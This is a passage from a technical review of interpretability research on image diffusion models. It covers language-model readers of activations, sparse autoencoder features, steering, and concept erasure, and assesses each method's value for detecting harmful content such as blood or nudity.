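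*Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) is the most thorough of the recent studies. It replaces the linear probe with an 8-billion-parameter language model that answers questions about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network compresses the activations into 64 vectors, which are fed to the language model with a question such as "What color is the capital letter A?" The training data came from 500,000 generated pictures, with five questions and answers for each. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a separate version of the system for each of denoising steps 6, 13 and 21 out of 28, and tested them on 1,000 new pictures.

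The questions covered both details in the prompt and details that the generator had filled in. At every step, the reader did better on both kinds than an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model that was given the one-step estimate of the picture. The gap was especially large at step 6. Readers that received no activations, or activations from a different picture, consistently did poorly, so the reader was not just guessing from what pictures typically contain.

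This comparison is fairer than the one by Chen and colleagues because the vision-language model was given the one-step estimate. It is still uneven, because the reader had been trained on about 2.5 million answers about this generator's pictures, while the vision-language model was a general-purpose model given blurry images. The study also lacks a control in which a reader gets the prompt as text. Accuracy on details from the prompt hardly changed between steps, as one would expect if the reader were recovering the prompt from the activations, and a prompt filter already has that information.

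The details that the generator filled in are better evidence. Questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint were nearly as easy to answer at step 6 as at step 21, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that layout forms early. Textures, clothing, hair, colours and the exact identity of objects became much easier to read later. If that pattern holds for harmful content, a monitor could detect early that a person is lying on the floor, but might not distinguish whether the red patch beside them is blood or a rug until later. As with any probe, poor accuracy at an early step could also reflect the reader's limits.

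A reader this powerful might have relied on accidental patterns, so Yamamoto and colleagues also tested whether its readings were connected to what the generator draws. They trained a small addition to the generator to change the reader's answers at step 6, for example from "photography" to "pencil". The pictures changed accordingly. With a tight limit on how much the picture could change overall, the method succeeded 41% of the time across eight attributes such as watercolour, sepia and rain, compared with 16% when the vision-language model replaced the reader. The tests covered one generator, and another AI model judged all the answers and pictures with no human check.

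None of this shows that the information lies along straight lines, since the reader is far from linear. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. Moving FLUX's activations steadily along a straight direction left the picture's original attribute in place for a while, then changed it abruptly. Moving them along a curved path produced the stages in between. A straight direction may therefore be enough to tell a clean bandage from a gory wound, but still be a poor measure of the amount of blood in pictures between the two, where near-boundary requests tend to fall.

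## Studies that break activations into features

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts, whereas a probe can find only a concept that someone has already chosen and illustrated with examples. The autoencoder learns to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. If this works, a single dictionary could supply detectors for many concepts, including some that nobody thought to look for.

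### Superposition

The method rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer can encode many more concepts than it has units. A layer with 1,152 activations per position can have at most 1,152 mutually perpendicular directions, and an image generator presumably needs more concepts than that. Under the hypothesis, the extra concepts have directions that overlap slightly. The overlaps rarely cause confusion because any one patch of a picture contains only a few concepts.

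For example, in the earlier layer with two units, "blood" lay along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose "snow" lies in the opposite direction, (−0.6, −0.8), "hospital bed" along (0.8, −0.6), and "forest" along (−0.8, 0.6). Because a concept's strength is never negative, opposite directions can represent different concepts, so two units can hold four. This fails when opposites occur together, because a patch with equal amounts of blood and snow has activations of (0, 0), the same as a patch with none of the four concepts. In a layer with a thousand units, directions can be nearly perpendicular, so concepts interfere with each other much less.

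### How a sparse autoencoder works

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, used a common design. If $x$ is the vector of activations at one position, the encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from those strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b .$$

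ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset $b$ to reduce the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. Another common version replaces TopK with a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which also pushes most of them to zero.

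In the two-unit layer, let $b$ be zero and let the encoder and the decoder use the same four directions. For the activation vector (2, 1), the encoder computes these scores:

| Feature | Calculation | Score | After ReLU and TopK with $k=2$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Blood | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Snow | −0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Hospital bed | 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forest | −0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 | −1 | 0 |

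The decoder adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and 1 × (0.8, −0.6), which gives (2, 1) again, so the error is zero. With $k=1$, only "blood" would remain, and the reconstruction would be (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 1.

In this example, the directions and their names were given. In practice, training has to find the directions, and the error is calculated without any reference to concepts such as blood or beds. A low error means that a few features are enough to describe the activations well, but those features may not match concepts a person would recognise.

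Training often leaves many features permanently inactive. To counter this, Tinaz and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which trains the features that have been inactive longest to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed.

### Features in Stable Diffusion

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net model. They added a little noise to real photographs, ran the network on them with an empty prompt, and pooled each layer's activations over all positions into 1,280 numbers. The autoencoders had 81,920 features, with 32 active at a time.

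Kim and colleagues measured how specific a feature was by taking the ten photographs that activated it most and calculating the standard deviation of their class numbers. A lower score means a more specific feature. On photographs of pets, features from a layer in the second half of the network were more specific to breeds than those from the bottleneck, scoring 8.59 against 9.48. Caltech-101 is a collection of objects such as ships and elephants, which can often be told apart by coarse shape, whereas terriers usually cannot. On that collection, the bottleneck features were more specific, scoring 9.35 against 21.33.

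This measure is rough because class numbers are arbitrary. Ten pictures drawn at random from 37 equally common breeds would score about 10, so the average feature was only somewhat more breed-specific than chance. The most active features were more specific. GPT-4o looked at the top pictures for 100 features from each layer and judged 47% of those in the later layer to be as specific as a breed, compared with 25% in the bottleneck. Kim and colleagues caution that such judgments are noisy. They also trained classifiers on the activations, which identified the breed 88.6% of the time from the later layer and 70.0% from the bottleneck. This supports ranking the later layer above the bottleneck, but each classifier had 40 million parameters and could have done much of the recognition itself.

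Studying photographs with a little added noise reveals little about how an image forms. In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov and colleagues trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a model that can generate an image in a single step. Tinaz and colleagues describe these features as highly interpretable, but note that a one-step model can't show how features develop over time, so they studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 denoising steps.

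Their training data came from 200,000 prompts. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of three blocks near the middle of the U-Net, at the first, middle and last steps. Each autoencoder had 5,120 features for 1,280 activations. They mainly analysed the run that receives the prompt. With 20 features active, the reconstructions captured between 45% and 65% of the variance in the activations from that run, so some concepts may lie in the variation the features miss.

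To name the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts and used existing vision models to identify and outline the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the region where the feature was active overlapped the object's outline with an intersection over union above 0.5. Bau and colleagues used the same measure for single units, but with a much looser cut-off of 0.04.

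Tinaz and colleagues then used the names to predict the composition of new pictures. For each noun in a prompt, they marked the positions where the most active features had names of similar meaning. At the first step, before the model had removed any noise, the marked region in the bottleneck overlapped the object's final outline with an intersection over union of about 0.26. If the two regions were the same size, about 41% of each would lie inside the other. At that point, the model's one-step estimate of the picture showed nothing recognisable. Accuracy rose until about halfway through generation and then levelled off.

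Because the prompt supplied the nouns, this test covers only where objects will appear, not which ones. The 0.26 figure is also hard to judge on its own, because always guessing the centre of the picture would overlap many objects too.

The steering tests are stronger evidence. To place an object in one quarter of the picture, Tinaz and colleagues added the directions of its features there and subtracted them everywhere else. They tried this with ten kinds of object, including dogs, books and phones. To change the style, they added the direction of a single feature, such as one for cartoons, across the whole picture.

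| Stage of generation | Object centred in the intended quarter | Picture closer to the intended style |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Final | 23% | 78% |

The object would land in the right quarter 25% of the time by chance, so only the early intervention clearly worked. This agrees with Chen and colleagues, who could move an object only during the first steps. The style scores are lenient because any increase in similarity to the target words counted as a success. Still, the average increase was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the others. Attempts to change the style in the early stage mostly rearranged the picture.

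The early interventions needed ten times the strength setting used in the middle stage. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the U-Net's skip connections, which carry information around the bottleneck, let much of the original layout through. A detector at the bottleneck might miss information for the same reason.

### Features in diffusion transformers

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to newer architectures. They trained 150 autoencoders on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two diffusion transformers that can generate a picture in one step. Each autoencoder had 18,432 features for 1,152 activations and was trained using pictures generated from 475,000 prompts. The autoencoders differed in the layer they were trained on, the sparsity rule, and how the activations were treated before or at the start of training.

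Reconstruction accuracy was a poor measure of dictionary quality. One autoencoder on an early layer of Nitro captured 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features. Small changes in training also had a large effect on how many features were used. For one SANA-Sprint autoencoder, setting the initial offset to the average activation instead of zero raised the share of features in use from 20% to 86%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Whether an autoencoder contains a usable feature for "blood" may therefore depend as much on how it was trained as on the generator.

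Xu and colleagues used written descriptions to search for features. For each feature, they collected the 64 image patches that activated it most, each from a different picture, and converted them into vectors with SigLIP 2, an encoder that places pictures and text in a common space. The weighted average of those vectors represents the feature, and a search returns the feature whose average is closest to the phrase's vector. Searching for "red dress" can return a feature for dresses in general. Subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" emphasises the colour.

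To test a retrieved feature, Xu and colleagues added its direction to the activations at the positions covering the object:

$$h' = h + \rho\,R\,\hat u .$$

Here $\hat u$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, $R$ is the typical length of an activation vector at that layer and step, and $\rho$ sets the strength. The test had 1,000 cases, such as turning a green dress red or opening a closed umbrella. With every dictionary, the pictures matched the description more closely on average, and subtracting the object's vector helped in all 45 comparisons. Changes to colour and texture worked better than changes to shape or state.

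The scores probably overstate how well the method works. SigLIP 2 both chose the feature and scored the result, and Xu and colleagues reported the best-scoring of ten strengths for each case. If SigLIP 2 matches a phrase to the wrong visual content, it could retrieve the wrong feature and still score the resulting image highly.

A second experiment avoided this by using classifiers trained to recognise artistic styles. Xu and colleagues suppressed one feature for each of ten styles. The classifiers stopped recognising the style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 44.0% of Nitro's. Suppressing a feature for a different style had that effect in only 3.5% and 1.2%. The researchers selected the best autoencoder for each generator on these same pictures, so the first two figures are somewhat optimistic, but they are still far higher than those for the wrong feature.

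Results varied widely between styles. Suppression removed the mosaic style from all of SANA-Sprint's target pictures but only 32.5% of Nitro's. It removed the neon lines style from 2.5% of SANA-Sprint's pictures and 90% of Nitro's. A feature that controls a concept well in one generator may have no good counterpart in another.

### Concepts that a generator leaves out or overuses

Autoencoders can also help to audit a generator from the outside. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared real photographs with pictures that four generators made from the photographs' captions. They ran both sets through DINOv2, the vision encoder, and trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on its activations. For each feature $k$, they compared its average strength in the two sets:

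$$\delta_k = \sigma\big(\text{mean of } z_k \text{ in generated pictures} - \text{mean of } z_k \text{ in real pictures}\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if $\delta_k$ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, cutoffs that correspond to a difference of about 2.2 in average strength. They found that some of the four generators, which included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, suppressed bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. The exaggerated concepts included palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

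Captions complicate the comparison because they can leave out things that the photograph shows. If a caption doesn't mention a bird feeder, the generator gets no particular cue to draw one. The features also come from DINOv2 and describe finished pictures, so they can't show whether or where a generator represents a bird feeder internally. The method could still help in safety work, for example by checking whether a generator adds nudity more often than one would expect from the captions.

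### Where the names come from

People rarely name features by hand at this scale, so the names depend on other models. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge how specific their features were. According to Tinaz and colleagues, Surkov's group had a vision-language model summarise what a few dozen pictures had in common, which can introduce that model's mistakes about counting or spatial relations. Object detectors avoid some of those mistakes but can name only what they can outline. Tinaz and colleagues therefore also inspected the top pictures themselves to identify styles.

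Naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly can also mislead, as Zimmermann and colleagues found with single units. A feature whose top 64 patches all show blood might respond moderately to red fabric.

Some features may have no sensible name. Tinaz and colleagues found several that were active only in a particular corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. They suggest that these are side effects of the sparsity rule, TopK, which lets the autoencoder use a fixed number of features at each position. When a position contains fewer concepts than that, training can still reduce the error by using the spare features for something meaningless.

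### Stability and splitting

If features reflect how a generator organises its activations, a second autoencoder trained from different random starting weights should find roughly the same ones. Xu and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders only once, so their results don't show whether this holds for diffusion transformers. They cite work on language models by Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. Bohacek and colleagues used an archetypal sparse autoencoder, a variant designed to find more consistent features across training runs. It keeps each feature's direction near a weighted average of real activations, which makes arbitrary directions less likely.

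Instability between runs matters more for explanation than for detection. If one run produces a single "blood" feature and the next produces separate features for wounds and stains, neither dictionary clearly reflects how the generator represents these concepts. A monitor could use either dictionary, provided that someone finds the right features again after each run and tests them.

Splitting is a more direct problem for monitors. Tinaz and colleagues often saw several features active on the same region, such as the food in a bowl, and suggest that one might represent food and another roundness. They also saw specific features replace a general one. Halfway through generation, the region predicted for the word "church" covered the whole building in one picture, but by the last step it left out the doors and windows, probably because features for doors and windows were active there instead.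 Researchers who study language models call a related effect feature absorption. A monitor that relied on one "blood" feature could miss a bloodstained bandage if a more specific feature for bandages was active instead.

### Comparison with simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder takes more work than a probe or a difference of averages, so it should have some advantage over them. Xu and colleagues compared their steering with a simple reference direction. They generated a second picture from an edited prompt and took the difference between the two pictures' average activations over the object. On SANA-Sprint, the best single feature achieved 86% of the improvement from this reference direction and disturbed the rest of the picture slightly more. The best results on Nitro and the slower SANA model were 78% and 86%, respectively.

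The comparison favours the reference, which uses activations from a picture that already shows the desired change. A feature from a finished dictionary can be reused for other pictures without generating a target each time, and it comes with example patches that a person can inspect. These practical advantages aren't evidence that features capture concepts better than ordinary directions do. Xu and colleagues note that in the AxBench tests on language models, steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than prompting and simple baselines.

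For detection, the relevant baseline for an autoencoder's features is a linear probe trained on the same labelled pictures. In *Revelio*, Kim and colleagues used classifiers to check which layers were informative, but these classifiers don't provide that baseline because they took activations before pooling as input and had far more parameters than a linear probe. They also weren't compared with the autoencoder's features on the same task.

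### Tying features to chosen concepts

Some researchers have responded to the naming problem by choosing the concepts in advance. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) begin with an ordinary autoencoder trained on the bottleneck of a U-Net that generates faces. The autoencoder has 65,536 features for 512 activations. For each concept, such as "smiling", they then train a linear map from the features to an edit of the activations. Training adjusts the map until the edited picture is closer to the description, as measured by CLIP. They take the features with the largest weights in the map as the features for that concept.

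To check the match, He and colleagues trained linear classifiers on these features alone, using equal numbers of faces with and without the concept, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Concept | Best feature alone | Best 16 features |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smiling | 67.1% | 99.3% |
| No beard | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair | 67.7% | 93.8% |
| Young | 65.5% | 85.5% |
| Big nose | 67.5% | 81.8% |

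Even with supervision, then, no single feature came close to containing the whole concept. For editing, however, He and colleagues got the best results with one feature. They divided the change in the intended attribute by the average change in other attributes, and this ratio fell as they added features. Because a single feature gives the cleanest edit but a poor detector, a monitor's designer can't use a steering test to decide how many features to read.

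On this ratio, CASL beat five editing methods for all five concepts, but often by small margins, such as 1.06 against 1.04 for "big nose". Each result came from 32 pictures, and the ratio varied between pictures by much more than that difference.

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, fix the concepts from the start. They worked on the prompt embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5, before any denoising. Every concept on their list, such as "blond hair", "gun" or "on horseback", has its own block of ten numbers. The block is zero for prompts without the concept and contains the same learned values for every prompt with it. Training finds these values, along with a decoder that turns the blocks into embeddings:

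$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert X - W_2\,\sigma(Y)\rVert_2 ,$$

where $X$ contains the prompt embeddings, $Y$ the blocks, $W_2$ the decoder weights, and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU.

El Harzli and colleagues could edit pictures with about 1,500 prompts by exchanging one block for another. They changed brown hair to blond in combinations that the training prompts did not include. The hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 pictures they inspected, although other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case. The version they tested has no encoder, so it can edit a concept that someone has already listed for a prompt, but it can't detect that concept in an unfamiliar prompt.

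Fixing the list of concepts gives up much of the reason for using an autoencoder. Nobody would have put "white space on documents" on a list of concepts to check, and a new kind of harmful picture wouldn't be on it either. A fixed block also represents every gun in the same way, whether it is a toy in a child's hand or a rifle pointed at someone. CASL loses less because it keeps its unsupervised dictionary, but it can name only concepts that someone has described. Labels don't remove the problem of correlated concepts. If most of the smiling faces in the training set are young, the features for "smiling" may partly represent youth.

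### Detecting harmful pictures

Systems such as SAeUron and Concept Steerers use features to remove concepts, which is a different task from detecting them. *D-Scope* includes a small detection test for nudity. Xu and colleagues used SANA-Sprint to generate pictures from pairs of prompts, one asking for nudity and the other for the same scene without it. People labelled each picture by what it actually showed. Using 77 labelled pictures, Xu and colleagues searched all 18,432 features of one autoencoder for the feature that best separated the pictures with nudity from those without. Each picture's score was the feature's average strength at the 16 positions where it was strongest.

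They then tested this feature on 118 new pictures of different scenes, 35 with nudity and 83 without. The harmless pictures included 40 chosen to be difficult, such as pictures of swimwear, sports clothing and bare limbs. The AUROC was 0.980, which means the feature ranked about 58 of the 2,905 possible pairs of one nude and one harmless picture the wrong way round. The same feature performed best whether the score averaged 4 positions or all 1,024, and the AUROC barely changed.

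This is good evidence that the activations contain information about nudity and that one feature can capture most of it. Single features did much worse on facial attributes in CASL. The difference may be because nudity is visually distinct, or because Xu and colleagues chose their feature by optimising directly for detection.

The test by Xu and colleagues is much weaker evidence that the feature would work as a monitor. They set no threshold, so the test gives no true-positive or false-positive rate, and they describe it as a controlled demonstration. They also didn't compare the feature with a linear probe, a prompt filter or an output classifier. A prompt filter might have done well. Of the 80 paired test pictures, 40 came from prompts that asked for nudity, and people judged 35 of the 80 to show it, so the wording alone probably identified most cases. Part of the feature's signal might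 even have come from the prompt. This could be tested with prompts that look innocent but produce nude pictures.

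## Experiments that change, locate or erase a concept

A probe can detect information that a generator never uses. To test whether the generator uses it, researchers change a feature, or some other direction in the activations, and check whether the concept changes in the picture while the rest stays mostly the same.

An experiment that removes a concept, such as blood, must also measure the damage to other concepts and show that it is small. Pushing the activations far enough along almost any direction ruins the picture, and a ruined picture shows no blood. If a direction has an effect only at strengths that never occur in normal generation, the network can respond to it but may not normally rely on it.

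### Steering at the U-Net's bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited pictures by changing the activations in the U-Net's bottleneck but not the networks' weights. Their models generated fairly narrow kinds of picture, such as faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms.

Their editing rule treats a denoising step as the sum of two parts. The first is the one-step estimate of the finished picture, $P_t$. The second, $D_t$, puts back some of the predicted noise so that the result has the right noise level for the next step. If $h_t$ stands for the bottleneck activations and $\Delta h_t$ for the change, the rule, which *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) restates in full, is

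$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;P_t(h_t+\Delta h_t) + D_t(h_t) ,$$

where $P_t$ follows the earlier formula for the one-step estimate and, if the step adds no fresh noise,

$$D_t(h) = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t;h) .$$

The change enters only the first part. If it entered both, the two effects would nearly cancel, because predicted noise has a minus sign in $P_t$ and a plus sign in $D_t$. For example, if $\bar\alpha$ is 0.36 at the current step and 0.41 at the next, raising one entry of the predicted noise by 1 lowers the first part by 0.85 and raises the second by 0.77. Changing both would therefore move the picture by only about 0.09.

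The edit applies only to the early steps, when the model forms the high-level content, as *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) explains. The middle steps run as usual, and the last steps add a little fresh noise to improve quality.

Kwon and colleagues report that the same change to the bottleneck activations has much the same effect on different pictures and a consistent effect across steps. They also describe the bottleneck as linear. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that, in practice, scaling the change up or down controls how much the picture's content changes. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that adding one difference vector to the bottleneck activations gives a face a smile. *Through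 Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) used the bottleneck of a latent diffusion model to impose an artist's style, and the activations for different artists stayed in separate clusters as the noise increased.

This is good evidence that U-Nets use some directions in the way the labels suggest, and it fits the result in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, where changing the activations moved an object. The method has two limits for monitoring. The bottleneck determines most of the high-level content, but *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* notes that it doesn't completely specify the picture. Diffusion transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 also have no equivalent coarse layer, so the method can't be applied to them directly.

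### Steering the prompt's embedding

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, intervened before denoising begins. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,072 features on the tenth of 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To steer, they encode a phrase that names the concept, in this case a list of nine terms for nudity, and add its decoded features to the embedding of the user's prompt:

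$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}(\lambda\, z_C) .$$

Here $x$ is the prompt's embedding, $z_C$ contains the feature strengths for the phrase, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. A negative $\lambda$ suppresses the concept.

The test used I2P, a public collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. An automatic detector found nudity in 17.8% of the images generated without steering. The share fell to 2.59% at a steering strength of $\lambda=-0.1$, 0.87% at $-0.3$ and 0.36% at $-0.5$. A steady decline as steering gets stronger is more convincing than a success at one strength.

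Steering damaged ordinary pictures only slightly. FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, rose from 16.71 to 18.67 on everyday captions. When 22 volunteers compared 50 pairs of harmless pictures, they preferred the steered one 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. Stronger steering sometimes changed details that should have stayed the same, such as the style of a bench.

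The I2P figures are somewhat optimistic because the autoencoder was trained on the I2P prompts. It's also unclear how much the autoencoder contributes. The method subtracts everything the phrase activates, without searching for a single "nudity" feature, so the obvious comparison is to subtract the phrase's embedding directly. Kim and Ghadiyaram don't list this among their baselines. They do list a negative prompt, which uses guidance to steer away from unwanted words, and it left 0.74%, more than their method did.

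Either way, the experiment shows that the pictures depend on what the text embedding contains, which was already accepted. It provides little evidence about how the denoising network represents nudity.

### Erasing a concept through its features

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) intervened inside the denoising network of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 50 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. The fine-tuned model came from UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing concepts.

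To find which cross-attention blocks produce style and objects, the researchers first disabled the blocks one at a time. Disabling one block made the style almost vanish. No block had such a clear effect on objects. Disabling the most important one degraded them noticeably but left them visible, which suggests that other blocks also help to draw them.

Cywiński and Deja then trained one sparse autoencoder for the style block and one for the object block, each with 20,480 features and on activations from all 50 denoising steps. To find the features for a concept, they compared pictures with and without it. If $\mu_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$, its score at a given step is

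$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(\text{with})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{with})} - \frac{\mu_i(\text{without})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{without})} .$$

A feature that supplies 3% of the total strength in pictures of dogs and 0.2% in other pictures scores 0.028. Most features score close to zero, and only the top few become targets.

During generation, the autoencoder breaks down the block's activations, and the method changes each target feature $f_i$ that is stronger than its overall average:

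$$f_i \;\leftarrow\; \gamma\,\mu_i(\text{with})\,f_i , \qquad \gamma<0 .$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activations and passes them on. The method adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that this error doesn't degrade the picture.

One feature and $\gamma=-1$ were enough to erase a style. A classifier no longer recognised the target style in 95.8% of pictures, but it still recognised other styles 99.1% of the time and objects 99.4% of the time. Cywiński and Deja also strengthened a style's features while the generator ran on an empty prompt, and the pictures took on that style. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the generator uses these features.

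Objects were harder to erase. Cats needed one feature, but trees and waterfalls needed 30 each, and $\gamma$ ranged from −5 to −30. If a feature has a strength of 0.8 and an average of 0.5 on pictures with the concept, setting $\gamma=-20$ changes its strength to −8, ten times the original size and in the opposite direction. An autoencoder feature never has a negative strength in normal operation, so the edit creates activations that would not otherwise occur in the network. The edit shows that this method can remove the object from the picture, but setting the feature to zero would have been a better test of whether the network needs that feature.

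The method also depends on the autoencoder's training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on half the styles, the method removed 99.8% of those styles but only 51.0% of the others.

The nudity test used the 4,703 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The number of exposed body parts that a detector found fell from 743 to 18, the lowest of the 11 methods compared. This required adding prompts for naked people to the autoencoder's training data.

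### Forcing each concept into one feature

Using 30 features for one object is awkward, since someone has to find the right set and some of the features may also serve other objects. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, tried to give every concept a single feature. They start with an ordinary autoencoder and assign each concept to its highest-scoring feature. Then they continue training with a loss that rewards the assigned feature for being active whenever the prompt names the concept:

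$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{assign}} = -\log \sigma(v_c) ,$$

where $v_c$ is the strength of the assigned feature before TopK and $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A further term discourages features for objects from being active together with features for styles. To erase a concept, they apply the rule from SAeUron to the one assigned feature.

The table gives results for removing objects and includes two older methods for comparison. UCE uses a formula to rewrite the attention weights that process the text, and SalUn fine-tunes the weights that matter most to the concept.

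| Method | Target object removed | Other objects still recognised | Styles still recognised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% |
| SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| SAeUron, as published | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% |
| SAeUron, rerun by Cassano and colleagues | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

A removal rate means little on its own, as UCE's row shows, because the method also damaged most of the other pictures. Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia gains 9.2 points over their own rerun of SAeUron, averaged across the three measures. The gain over SAeUron's published figures is only 1.6 points, and in that comparison SAEmnesia removes more of the target but does more damage to everything else. SalUn still has the best average for objects.

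The damage increases as more concepts are removed. After Cassano and colleagues used SAEmnesia to remove nine objects, the removal rate was 92.4%, but the average recognition rate for everything else was 60.9%. Similar concepts also continued to interfere with each other. Cats and dogs still shared a top feature at ten denoising steps, the same number as before the extra training.

A single feature did not fully capture nudity either. Suppressing the one assigned to it left 47 detections on the I2P test, compared with 18 for SAeUron, which used 205 features. Suppressing two features left 9, but with a multiplier of −600. Cassano and colleagues suggest that nudity was too rare in the training data for one feature to represent it. Another possible reason is that "nudity" covers several things the generator draws separately, in which case a detector with a single nudity feature would have trouble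 too.

### Erasure in newer generators

Most of these experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. It also tested two Infinity models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of denoising it.

In all of these generators, a small layer converts the text encoder's output into the form that the image network uses. Kumar and colleagues replaced this layer with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. To erase "Van Gogh", they found the features that are active for those words and rewrote the decoder so that these features produce the output for an empty prompt, which gives the words roughly the same effect as blank text.

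An AI model judged whether the pictures still showed the concept. Since it often failed to recognise a style even in pictures from the unmodified generators, the removal rates need a baseline:

| Generator | Target style not recognised, before | After | Target object not recognised, before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 70% | 6% | 68% |
| FLUX | 68% | 89% | 5% | 93% |

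FLUX's 89% for styles is therefore less impressive than its 93% for objects. For both generators, the AI model recognised the other objects about as often as before. On the I2P prompts, nudity detections for FLUX fell from 605 to 153. SAeUron achieved a much larger reduction on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though the generators and test conditions differ.

Text enters Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX in two places. One layer passes on the embedding of each word, and another uses a single summary of the whole prompt to adjust the network's layers. Kumar and colleagues found that they had to edit both layers to suppress a concept effectively. The Infinity models also receive a summary of the prompt, but editing the word-by-word layer alone was enough.

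This edit blocks the concept's words where text enters the image network and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It isn't evidence that the network has lost the ability to draw the object, or that its later layers represent the object in any particular way.

### Tracing a concept to particular layers

SAeUron's search for the right block was a simple case of localisation. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) applied a more systematic method, causal tracing. For the prompt "a red car", the researcher first runs the generator normally and saves the activations, then runs it with a corrupted text embedding, which makes the car lose its colour. A third run uses the same corrupted embedding but restores the saved activations in one layer. If the car turns red again, that layer carries enough information to produce the colour.

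The study traced information about objects, actions, colours and styles through early versions of Stable Diffusion. In the U-Net, this information was spread over several layers, which differed between kinds of attribute. In the text encoder, one early layer accounted for all four kinds.

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that causal tracing was less effective on the newer models SDXL and DeepFloyd. It introduces a replacement method that searches for the layers where a different text input changes the attribute, which worked across several U-Net models. For style, the study narrowed the search to a small set of neurons.

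Editing only the located layers has worked less well in diffusion transformers. Kumar and colleagues adapted the 2024 study's editing method by disabling three neighbouring layers at a time and measuring how much worse the pictures matched 100 everyday captions. The most influential attention layers were 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1 to 3 in FLUX. Editing only those layers removed 38% of target objects from Stable Diffusion 3.5, while UCE, which edits the attention layers throughout the network, removed 84%. For FLUX, the figures were 36% and 87%. The two methods also use different formulas, and Kumar and colleagues looked for layers that matter to prompts in general rather than to one concept. Still, the gap suggests that a few layers don't control objects on their own in these generators.

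### The dispute over memorised images

Image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly when given its caption. This copying is a good test of whether a network stores something in one place, because there is a specific picture to look for.

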